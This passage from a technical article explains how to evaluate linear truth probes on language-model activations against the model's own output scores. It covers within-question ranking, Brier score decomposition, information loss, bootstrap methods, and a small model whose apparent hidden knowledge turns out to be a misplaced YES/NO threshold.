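| First topic | Second topic | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Win | 8,100 |
| First topic | First topic | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| Second topic | Second topic | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| Second topic | First topic | 10 × 10 = 100 | Loss | 0 |

The AUROC is 9,000 / 10,000 = 0.90. The reader is also perfectly calibrated, with 90% accuracy and a resolution of 0.16 out of a possible 0.25. This is real predictive success on the mixture, and it would help someone who had to filter one. But within each topic the AUROC is only 0.50, so the reader can't tell that topic's true statements from its false ones.

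Weather forecasting has the same problem. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warned that scores can mislead when researchers pool forecasts from places and dates that differ in how often the event occurs. A forecaster who knew only that one town is wet and another is dry would appear skilful on the pooled data, even if they couldn't tell a wet day from a dry one in either town.

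The tool-call probes may have benefited in this way. The 750 test calls per model include sets in Python, Java and JavaScript. If a model makes more mistakes in one language than in another, a probe can separate correct calls from incorrect ones better by detecting the language.

### Ranking within a question and across questions

In tests of question answering, a probe that detects how hard a question is will separate right answers from wrong ones without assessing the answers, because a model gets nearly all its answers to easy questions right and nearly all its answers to hard ones wrong. To rule this out, researchers sample several answers to each question, pair each correct answer with each wrong answer to the same question, and measure the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A probe that gives all answers to a question the same score gets 0.5 if ties count as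 half.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found that calibration is a poor guide to how well confidence scores distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested four ways of getting a model's confidence in its own answers, on nine models and four datasets. When the model stated its confidence as 0 or 1, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.005, the best of the four methods, but the correct answer got the higher confidence in only 52.2% of pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the worst of the four. Using the probability that the model assigned to "1" as the confidence score gave an ECE of 0.030 and ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly. This method was also the most useful of the four for choosing among several answers to the same question.

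The gap between pooled and within-question ranking can also be large for detectors that read activations. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, sampled ten answers per question and tested three trained detectors of false answers. On TruthfulQA, the HARP detector had a pooled AUROC of 0.775 for a Qwen model and 0.796 for a Llama model, but a within-question AUROC of 0.678 for both. The team's own detector dropped less, from 0.878 to 0.821 for Qwen and from 0.892 to 0.827 for Llama. Part of the drop may occur because the within-question figure excludes questions the model always got right or always got wrong. On a dataset that supplies a passage containing the answer, HARP did slightly better within questions than across them.

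Sharma and colleagues also show that splitting the data carelessly inflates results. If some answers to a question are in the training set and others are in the test set, a detector can learn which questions the model gets wrong. On one set of search-engine questions, HARP's pooled AUROC for the Qwen model was 0.810 with such a split and 0.677 when all answers to each question were kept together.

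A probe can pass the within-question test even when it is unclear what the probe detects. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether it would solve a logic puzzle. Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But the depth of the required proof and the length of the prompt were enough to predict success with an AUROC of 0.686, so much of what the probe predicted could be predicted from the question.

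On a second set of puzzles, Kirin compared answers to the same question, and the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. The probe's scores therefore reflected more than question difficulty, but apparently nothing that couldn't be learned from the text.

Showing that a model knows a particular fact requires comparing the scores of different answers to the same question. For example, a book's real author should score higher than other plausible names. If every answer to an obscure question scores low, that shows at most that the model is unsure. A test on single statements should compare statements that differ only in the fact at issue, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". The advantage that Orgad and colleagues found for a probe on Mistral's trivia answers comes from comparing answers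 to different questions. It is evidence that the probe predicts errors better, but weaker evidence that the model encodes the right answer.

A working detector needs to rank right answers above wrong ones across questions as well as within each question. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one question score 0.9 and 0.8, and those to another score 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking within each question is perfect, but no single cut-off classifies all four answers correctly.

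### Hidden knowledge measured within questions

Gekhman and colleagues test for hidden knowledge by ranking answers to the same question. For each question, they pair correct answers with wrong ones and compute K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They do this separately for scores from the model's output and scores from a probe, then average each K over the questions. They count a result as hidden knowledge only if the probe's average is higher by a statistically significant margin.

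The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions per model, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. The study sampled 1,000 answers per question, added the correct one if the model had not produced it, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was correct. It compared three output scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked.

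The probe was a linear classifier trained on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly on its first attempt. For each question, the training data included that correct answer and a wrong one sampled later. Without this precaution, most correct answers would come from questions the model can answer and most wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe might learn to detect which questions the model can answer.

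One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine of the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are correct, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's answer probability ranks three of these pairs correctly, its judgment of correctness ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight.

The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question, and its lead over the best output score is the 40% average relative gap mentioned earlier. In 7.2% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Recalibrating the output scores without changing their order could not reverse the probe's leads, and a probe that only recognises easy questions could not have produced them.

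The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because a relative gap of 40% could mean 0.50 against 0.70 or 0.60 against 0.84. K also gives no credit for ties, so a method that scores every answer the same gets 0 instead of 0.5. In the Volvo example, the model's judgment scores "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both at 0.980, which counts as a failure. When the team used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The correct answer was often missing from the sample, and adding it in those cases brought accuracy to 32.0%.

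The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe learned from labels. Under the definition, the probe has to beat every possible score computed from the output, but the study tried only three. A combination of output scores fitted to the same 2,000 questions might close some of the gap.

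## Splitting a forecast score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The ECE and the AUROC measure different qualities on different scales, so when a probe has both a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the model's output, they don't show how much of the probe's overall lead comes from calibration. The Brier score can show this because it measures the overall quality of a reader's probabilities in a single number. It splits exactly into a part for miscalibration, a part for discrimination and a part that is the same for every reader.

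### The Brier score

Let p be a reader's probability that a statement is true, and let y be the truth (1 or 0). The penalty for that statement is (p − y)², and the Brier score is the average penalty over all statements, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. A reader that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

Glenn Brier developed the score at the US Weather Bureau because he wanted a way to check forecasts that forecasters could not game. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones. Ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

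A forecaster cannot improve the expected score by stating anything other than an honest probability. Suppose she believes that the chance of rain is q and states p. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the absolute difference between p and y is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 if she states 0.7 and only 0.30 if she states 1, so she has an incentive to exaggerate.

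### Murphy's split, line by line

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts. His derivation was long, and the steps below follow a short one from *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. As in the formula for resolution, group k has n_k statements, a share f_k of them are true, and the share true across all groups is ȳ. The reader gives every statement in group k the same probability, p_k.

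1. In group k, a share f_k of the statements get the penalty (1 − p_k)² and the rest get p_k². The group's average penalty is f_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − f_k)p_k².
2. Multiplying out gives p_k² − 2p_k f_k + f_k.
3. Adding and subtracting f_k² turns this into (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).
4. Averaging over the groups gives Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − f_k)² + Σ (n_k / n) f_k(1 − f_k).
5. The last sum equals ȳ − Σ (n_k / n) f_k², because the group shares average to ȳ. Resolution, Σ (n_k / n)(f_k − ȳ)², equals Σ (n_k / n) f_k² − ȳ². So the last sum in step 4 is ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus resolution.

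The result, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) states in forecasters' terms, is

Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(f_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ),

or, for short, score = MCB − DSC + UNC.

MCB is miscalibration. It uses the same gaps as the ECE but squares them, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones. Forecasters call it "reliability", although a high value is bad. DSC is discrimination, which here is the same as resolution. It has a minus sign because more discrimination lowers the score. UNC is uncertainty, which depends only on the share of statements that are true.

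Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (2017), explains the parts using three Brier scores: (1) the score of the original probabilities, (2) the score of the recalibrated probabilities, in which each p_k becomes f_k, and (3) the score of a reader that always outputs the base rate ȳ. MCB is the first score minus the second, which is the improvement available from recalibration. DSC is the third minus the second, which is how much the recalibrated reader improves on the base rate. UNC is the third score.

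Because of UNC, Brier scores from different test sets are not comparable. If only 10% of the statements are true, a reader that ignores them and always outputs 0.1 scores 0.09.

### Three readers

Suppose a test set has 100 statements, of which 50 are true, and three readers judge all of them.

- Reader A gives 0.95 to 60 statements, of which 42 are true, and 0.60 to the other 40, of which 8 are true.
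- Reader B sorts the statements into the same two groups but gives them 0.70 and 0.20.
- Reader C gives 0.90 to 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 0.10 to the other 50, of which 5 are true.

Reader A's score, penalty by penalty, is

(42 × 0.05² + 18 × 0.95² + 8 × 0.40² + 32 × 0.60²) / 100 = 0.2915.

The 18 false statements at 0.95 account for more than half of this. In A's two groups, the observed frequencies are 42/60 = 0.70 and 8/40 = 0.20, so the three parts are

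MCB = 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.20)² = 0.0375 + 0.0640 = 0.1015

DSC = 0.6 × (0.70 − 0.50)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.0240 + 0.0360 = 0.06

UNC = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

and 0.1015 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.2915, as it should be.

Reader B's probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so its MCB is zero. It has the same groups as A, so its DSC is also 0.06, and its score is 0 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.19. Reader C is calibrated too, but its groups are purer. Its DSC is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16, which gives a score of 0.09.

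| Reader | Brier score | MCB | DSC | UNC | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2915 | 0.1015 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.74 |
| B | 0.19 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 74% | 0.74 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 90% | 0.90 |

B's accuracy is 24 points higher than A's only because B is better calibrated. Both of A's probabilities are above 0.5, so A labels every statement true, while B labels the second group false and is right about 32 of the 40 statements in it. Subtracting 2.0 from both of A's logits gives probabilities of 0.72 and 0.17, which cuts its MCB to about 0.0006 and raises its accuracy to 74%, matching B's. C beats B only because it discriminates better, and no recalibration of B that keeps its two groups could close that gap.

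A also scores worse than a reader that always outputs 0.5, even though A's outputs carry information about which statements are true. This happens whenever MCB is larger than DSC. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model's output is uninformative.

### Other scores, including accuracy

The split doesn't depend on squared error. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score has one, for any finite number of outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg had shown it for two outcomes in 1982, which Bröcker learned only late in writing the paper. The proof replaces the squared gap with a divergence d(p, q), the extra penalty that a forecaster should expect from stating p when the true chance is q. MCB is then the average divergence between the stated probability and the observed frequency, DSC is the average divergence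 between the base rate and the observed frequency, and UNC is again the score of the base rate. For the Brier score, d(p, q) is (p − q)². For the log loss, it is

q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

Accuracy can be split as well. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the error rate is a proper score, but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls. Its MCB is the share of verdicts that recalibration corrects minus the share it makes wrong. For Reader A, recalibration changes the verdict on 40 statements, correcting 32 and making 8 wrong, so the MCB is 0.24.

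Suppose now that A is a model's output and C is a probe. The table splits the probe's lead under three scores.

| Score | A | C | Lead of C | Due to calibration | Due to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.292 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.102 (50%) | 0.100 (50%) |
| Log loss | 0.895 | 0.325 | 0.570 | 0.328 (58%) | 0.242 (42%) |
| Error rate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 (60%) | 0.16 (40%) |

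All three scores attribute a substantial part of the lead to each cause, but no single percentage is correct. A claim that "most" of a probe's advantage is calibration is therefore incomplete without the score used. The error rate is the obvious choice for explaining a claim about accuracy, because the Brier score and the log loss also count slope errors that never change a verdict. For example, halving the logits of the overconfident reader from the discussion of calibration lowers its Brier score from 0.234 to 0.221 without changing any verdict.

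### Probabilities that rarely repeat

Murphy's formula assumes that many statements share each probability. Probes and logit margins rarely produce the same number twice, so researchers group the probabilities into bins, as they do for the ECE. This causes two problems. The first is that the parts no longer add up exactly to the score, because the formula treats all the probabilities in a bin as equal to their average. The discrepancy is often small. Siegert's 2017 paper reports a discrepancy of 0.00007 for 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last.

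The choice of recalibration method matters far more. With five bins, those summer forecasts had an MCB of 0.022 and a DSC of 0.125. Fitting a logistic curve to the same forecasts and outcomes gave an MCB of 0.010, less than half as large, and a DSC of 0.113.

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid having to choose bins by always recalibrating with isotonic regression, which determines the bins from the data. They then compute the three Brier scores and take the differences. With the Brier score or any other proper score, the parts add up exactly and neither MCB nor DSC can be negative.

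For the six statements used earlier to explain isotonic regression, the Brier score is 0.191 for the original scores and 0.111 for the isotonic estimates. Half the statements are true, so UNC is 0.25. MCB is 0.191 − 0.111 = 0.080, and DSC is 0.25 − 0.111 = 0.139.

The isotonic split also reveals a real counterpart to Reader A. Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the split to rain forecasts for Niamey on 86 days in 2016, for which the uncertainty term (UNC) was 0.244.

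| Forecast | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre's weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Past rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The European Centre's weather model, one of the best in the world, scored worse on rain in Niamey than both the base rate and a forecast based on past records. Yet its DSC was higher than that of the records-based forecast, and after recalibration it would have scored 0.200 on these days, against 0.212 for the records. Someone who compared only the overall scores might have wrongly concluded that the model was worse than past records at distinguishing rainy days from dry ones.

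### Lower calibration error, worse predictions

Recalibration can also do damage if a researcher judges it only by calibration error. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a 2022 result by Gupta and Ramdas on neural networks that classify images by giving each class a probability. Gupta and Ramdas recalibrated the probabilities for each class separately by histogram binning, which replaces every probability in a bin with how often the class occurred in that bin. Researchers usually then rescale the new probabilities so that they add up to one. Gupta and Ramdas found that skipping this step greatly reduced the calibration error and called this one of their most striking findings, but they did not report accuracy or any proper score.

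Resin computed both for seven networks. The averages below are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with scores multiplied by 100. On this scale, the uncertainty term (UNC) is 9.

| Method | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 | 95.1% |
| Histogram binning without rescaling | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 | 89.0% |
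| Smoothed isotonic regression with rescaling | 0.764 | 0.047 | 8.283 | 95.0% |

Binning cut miscalibration (MCB) by 0.054 but also cut discrimination (DSC) by 1.105, so the Brier score more than doubled. Binning gives every probability in a bin the same new value, which erases the differences between the images in that bin. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Smoothed isotonic regression improved calibration less than binning did but preserved discrimination.

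The standard of calibration affects how much of the damage counts as lost discrimination. In the table, each class is checked separately. In an appendix, Resin also uses a stricter standard, under which the ten probabilities for an image must be right together. The unscaled probabilities do badly on it because they don't add up to one. MCB rises from 0.059 to 0.604, DSC falls from 8.279 to 7.772, and each accounts for about half of the loss. The fall in accuracy is the same under either standard. For true-or-false judgments the two standards are equivalent, because the probability of "false" is always one minus the probability of "true".

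Tests that look only at calibration can also favour the worse forecaster. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) compared two models that forecast the daily variance of returns on a stock-index future. The model that used prices from within the trading day had the better (lower) overall score, 1.775 against 2.522, and higher discrimination. But it failed a standard calibration test that the other model passed easily. Banking regulators rely heavily on such tests, so they may reject the more informative model.

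### Information that the output does not carry

DSC measures how much a reader's scores reveal about truth, but not how much more they could have revealed. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, add a term for this missing information. It compares what a classifier's score reveals with what the features it is computed from reveal. The same algebra applies to a language model if the features are the model's hidden state (its activations) and the score is the probability that its output gives to YES, though they don't discuss language models.

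For each statement, let

- s be the output's probability that the statement is true,
- r be the share of true statements among all those with the same s,
- h be the share of true statements among all those with the same hidden state.

If the output is a function of the hidden state, then

Brier score = average of (s − r)² + average of (r − h)² + average of h(1 − h).

The first term is miscalibration (MCB). The second is the information loss, which is how much truth varies with the hidden state among statements that get the same output. The third is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who can use the whole hidden state. This is called a chain decomposition because further levels of information can be added in the same way. Recalibration can remove the first term but not the second, because it can change the value given to a group of statements with the same output but cannot split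 the group.

The three readers can illustrate this. Double the test set to 200 statements, and suppose that Reader A is the output and that C's score is everything the hidden state reveals about truth. One way for the two readers' groups to overlap is this:

| A's score | C's score | Statements | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 90 | 81 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 30 | 3 | 0.10 |
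| 0.60 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 70 | 7 | 0.10 |

Of the 120 statements at 0.95, 84 are true, so r is 0.70 for all of them. The hidden state shows that 30 of them are probably false, which the output does not. The information loss is

(90 × 0.2² + 30 × 0.6² + 10 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.1²) / 200 = 0.10.

A's score of 0.2915 is therefore the sum of 0.1015 for miscalibration, 0.10 for information loss and 0.09 for remaining uncertainty. The information loss equals C's DSC minus A's (0.16 − 0.06), as it always does when the larger body of information determines the smaller one. Bröcker proves the general version, which implies that a forecast computed from another forecast never has higher resolution than the original.

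The choice of hidden state matters. The model's output is a function of the final vector at the position where the answer begins, and also of all the vectors at an earlier layer together. A typical probe uses a single mid-layer vector, which generally doesn't determine the output because later layers also use the vectors of other tokens. Even the best possible probe on that vector could therefore discriminate worse than the output.

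### Why the class of readers must be limited

If any function can be used to read the hidden state, the information loss does not depend on what the model has learned. A positive value would still mean that the activations contain more information about truth than the output does, which is why it can seem to be the evidence needed to support claims about hidden knowledge.

Two different statements almost never produce the same vector of thousands of numbers, so the hidden state identifies the statement. Since each statement is either true or false, an unrestricted reader could be a lookup table that pairs every possible vector with the correct label. For such a reader, h is always 0 or 1, the remaining uncertainty is zero, and all of the recalibrated output's error counts as information loss. For Reader A, this loss is 0.19.

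The same is true of an untrained network with random weights. Its vectors also differ from statement to statement, so the lookup table works just as well. If its output is unrelated to truth, the information loss is 0.25, the highest value possible when half the statements are true. By this measure, a network that has learned nothing would have the maximum amount of hidden knowledge. All of that knowledge comes from the lookup table, which would work equally well on the text of the statements alone.

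The measure also fails in the other direction. The logit margin is a single number, but with enough decimal places it too differs for almost every statement. If the researcher also allows an unrestricted function of the margin, the information loss drops to zero. The result depends entirely on which functions the researcher allows on each side of the comparison.

A useful comparison has to specify both classes of predictor in advance. For example, a researcher might compare linear probes on one layer, trained with a given penalty on 2,000 labelled statements, with isotonic functions of the logit margin. The information loss is then the difference between the best expected Brier scores that the two classes can reach. A loss of 0.10 means that the best linear probe's expected score is 0.10 lower (better) than that of the best recalibrated margin, but it doesn't measure all the information in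 the layer.

Once the classes are restricted, the proof that the loss cannot be negative no longer applies. A linear probe may do worse than the output just because the model combines its activations in a way no linear probe can copy. Adding the recalibrated margin to the probe's inputs largely avoids this, since the best probe in the larger class can then do at least as well as the margin alone.

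Limiting the class also doesn't stop a probe from learning the task from its labels. One check, besides comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the words, is to fit the same kind of probe to the activations of an untrained network. If that probe does as well, the original probe's lead over the output is little evidence of what the trained network has learned. The choice of class therefore needs a reason, such as that its probes are simple enough to be unlikely to compute the truth themselves, though people can reasonably disagree about how simple that is.

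### Estimating the parts from data

All of these parts are properties of a reader over an unlimited supply of statements, and researchers have to estimate them from a test set. The usual estimate of DSC is too high on average. Even if a reader's scores are random, some groups will contain more true statements than others by chance, and the formula counts that variation as discrimination. With random scores in K equal groups, the expected DSC is

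ȳ(1 − ȳ)(K − 1) / (n − 1).

For 100 statements, half of them true, split into ten groups, this is 0.023. A reader that guesses therefore gets more than a third of the DSC of Readers A and B.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, measured the bias in a simulation with a known answer. Each trial had 250 forecasts with six possible values, and the true DSC was 0.029. Over 100 trials, the usual estimate was too high by 0.0032 on average. A correction due to Ferro and Fricker reduced the error to −0.0003. It subtracts the expected chance variation within the groups and adds back a smaller term for chance variation in the base rate:

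corrected DSC = DSC − (1 / n) Σ n_k f_k(1 − f_k) / (n_k − 1) + ȳ(1 − ȳ) / (n − 1).

The sum excludes groups with only one statement. MCB has the same upward bias, and its correction subtracts the same sum. For Reader B with 100 statements, the corrected DSC is 0.059 and the corrected MCB is −0.004. Negative estimates are normal after bias correction when the true miscalibration is near zero, even though the true value cannot be negative.

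Isotonic regression has a related problem because it fits its bins to the labels. Dimitriadis and Puke consider it prone to overfitting and prefer to recalibrate with a straight line, which has only two parameters. They use the linear fit to test whether two forecasters differ in MCB or DSC. When they compared professionals' and consumers' inflation forecasts, the overall scores were typically not significantly different, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination (DSC).

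Researchers can also avoid the upward bias by fitting the recalibration on one set of statements and scoring it on another. With few labels, they can use cross-fitting:

1. Divide the test statements into five parts.
2. Fit the recalibration on four parts and apply it to the fifth.
3. Repeat this until every statement has a recalibrated probability from a fit that did not use its label.
4. Compute MCB and DSC from the three Brier scores.

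This gives conservative estimates. A recalibration fitted to limited data is worse than the ideal one, so both MCB and DSC tend to be too low, and either can be negative. For example, when Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated a random forest that predicts credit risk, its average log loss on the test data rose from 0.501 to 0.549 across 100 random splits of the data.

The last step is to check whether the difference between two readers could be due to chance. Both readers judge the same statements, so a researcher should use a paired bootstrap. She randomly draws a sample of statements, with replacement, as large as the original test set, and keeps both readers' scores for each one. She then recomputes the difference in DSC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. Pairing helps because some statements are hard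 for both readers, and this shared difficulty partly cancels in the difference. For the difference in Brier score between B and C on the 200 statements above, the standard error is about 0.017 with pairing and 0.023 without it.

The simple bootstrap assumes that the statements are independent or at least interchangeable, and Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that this may not hold. The assumption often fails in tests of truth probes, which may include a statement and its negation, or ten answers to the same question. The researcher should then use a clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole questions instead of single statements. If the 200 statements came from 20 questions with ten answers each, and the differences between the readers had a correlation of 0.3 within a question, the standard error would roughly double, to 0.033. C's lead of 0.10 would still be significant, but a lead of 0.05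 would not.

Cross-fitting must also keep all answers to a question in the same part, just as the split between a probe's training and test sets must.

Bootstrapping the test set treats the probe as fixed. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado distinguish this from resampling the training data and refitting everything, which usually gives wider intervals. The narrower interval is enough for a claim about one particular probe. But another sample of training statements would have produced a different probe, so the wider interval is needed to claim that a layer's activations support better discrimination than the output does.

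## How a misplaced threshold can look like hidden knowledge

A probe can be more accurate than a model's output without being better at separating true statements from false ones, so step 2 of the argument from accuracy to lying can fail. It failed for the constructed Reader A because the reader's cut-off was in the wrong place. Villuri and colleagues found a real model with the same fault and measured how much of a probe's lead in accuracy the fault explained.

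### What accuracy depends on

Suppose that half the statements are true, and that the logit margins of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width. Let d be the distance between the centres of the curves, and k the distance from the cut-off at zero up to the midpoint between them, both in standard deviations of one curve. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

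accuracy = ½ Φ(d/2 + k) + ½ Φ(d/2 − k) and AUROC = Φ(d / √2).

AUROC depends only on d, while accuracy also depends on k. The table applies the formula to a good ranking and a very good one. It gives the offset as the distance from zero to the average margin, measured in standard deviations of all the margins together.

| Offset | Accuracy if AUROC is 0.887 | Accuracy if AUROC is 0.980 |
|---|---|---|
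| 0 | 80% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 85% |
| 1 | 65% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 50% |

At an offset of two standard deviations, both models are close to guessing, and the better ranking no longer helps.

Psychologists separate the same two quantities when they study how people detect faint signals. They call d the sensitivity, written d′, and the position of the cut-off the criterion, written c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate both from yes-or-no answers. With H for the share of true statements that get a YES, FA for the share of false ones that do, and z for the inverse of Φ,

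d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA)).

If a model always answers YES, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1 and their z-scores are infinite, so we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has any sensitivity.

If a model's probabilities are miscalibrated but in the right order, only an offset can lower its accuracy on a two-way choice. Suppose that a statement with margin m has true log-odds of α + βm, with β positive. The best rule is to answer YES when α + βm is above zero, or equivalently when m is above −α/β. If α is zero, this cut-off is zero for every β, so the model already answers as well as its margins allow, however overconfident it is. If the reliability diagram is curved but always rises, accuracy likewise depends only on where the curve crosses a frequency of one half.

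This assumes that the model always gives its more likely answer. But chatbots often sample, picking YES with the probability implied by the margin, so the slope also matters. A true statement with a margin of 2 gets a YES 88% of the time, and doubling the margin raises that to 98%. Temperature changes the slope by dividing the logits before sampling. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three models answer open trivia questions at seven temperatures. One of them, the base version of Llama-3-8B, fell from 59.2% accuracy at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0.

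### A model that answered YES 1,200 times

Villuri and colleagues tested whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Their 600 problems apply each of 30 patterns of logical deduction, 8 to 16 steps long, to 20 subjects. Each problem appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a conclusion that does not follow. The prompt lists the premises, states one of the two conclusions and asks for a single word, YES or NO.

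Each foil differs from the true conclusion by one edit. In 527 of the 600, the edit turns an affirmative claim into a negative one or the reverse. Others exchange two parts of the sentence. In one true conclusion, an application builds successfully and a module passes as tested. Its foil swaps the application and the module, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell the two conclusions apart. Another language model wrote these foils and might have left traces of its style, so the team produced 503 more with fixed rules, such as negating the main clause.

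Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 items and to the 503 extra foils. Its accuracy on the 1,200 items was exactly 50%, while a linear probe on its activations had an accuracy of 89.8% and an AUROC of 0.964. The model's own logit margin, with no probe and no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. The model still answered YES every time because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Someone who saw only the two accuracies might conclude that the model was hiding the right verdicts.

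The probe's score would mean little if the probe had learned to recognise the 30 patterns, so the team trained it on 29, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for all 30. They also chose the layer using only the training patterns. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on every pattern. Two scores computed from the text did much worse, with word overlap between conclusion and premises reaching 0.759 and a general-purpose text encoder reaching 0.642.

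A conclusion can also sound wrong regardless of the premises. To measure this, the team removed the premises from the prompt or replaced them with those of another problem, and trained new probes. The AUROC dropped from 0.962 to 0.817 without premises and to 0.828 with the wrong ones. Much of what the probe detects is therefore the plausibility of the conclusion rather than logic. The proportion depends on the type of foil. For negated conclusions, a probe trained without the premises still reached 0.933. For foils that swap who does what to whom, it reached only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for the probe with the premises, so the model must be using the premises for those foils.

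### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is the main problem, moving it should recover most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off for the margin on 29 patterns and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, about what the bell-curve formula predicts for an AUROC of 0.887. The fitted cut-off was 2.93, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for YES, so even a YES probability of 0.93 from this model is better read as a NO.

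Platt scaling also fits a slope but did no better, as expected from the argument about slopes. Setting the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0%, and this requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Adjusting one number, the cut-off, therefore closes 31.0 points of the probe's 39.8-point lead, leaving 8.8.

The right threshold depends on the prompt. When the team fitted a threshold on one phrasing and applied it to another, accuracy was 77–83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63–75% if the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. They also tried a standard correction for models that favour one answer, which estimates the offset from prompts with placeholders instead of real content. This raised accuracy only to 55.9%.

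Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. Four examples reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01. Accuracy on the 1,120 items not used for examples rose to 81.4%, or 81.9% when scoring the first token instead of the full reply. The AUROC, which measures how well the margins rank valid above invalid conclusions, barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so there is little evidence that the examples taught the model logic. The examples did change the ranking of many individual items, though, rather than shifting every margin by the same amount. The rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79.

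Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised its accuracy to 90.2%. No cut-off on the original margins could achieve that, so written reasoning evidently improves the ranking too.

### Larger models and other prompts

The offset disappears in the larger models of the same family, and most of the probe's lead goes with it.

| Measurement | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
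| Accuracy, likelier of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

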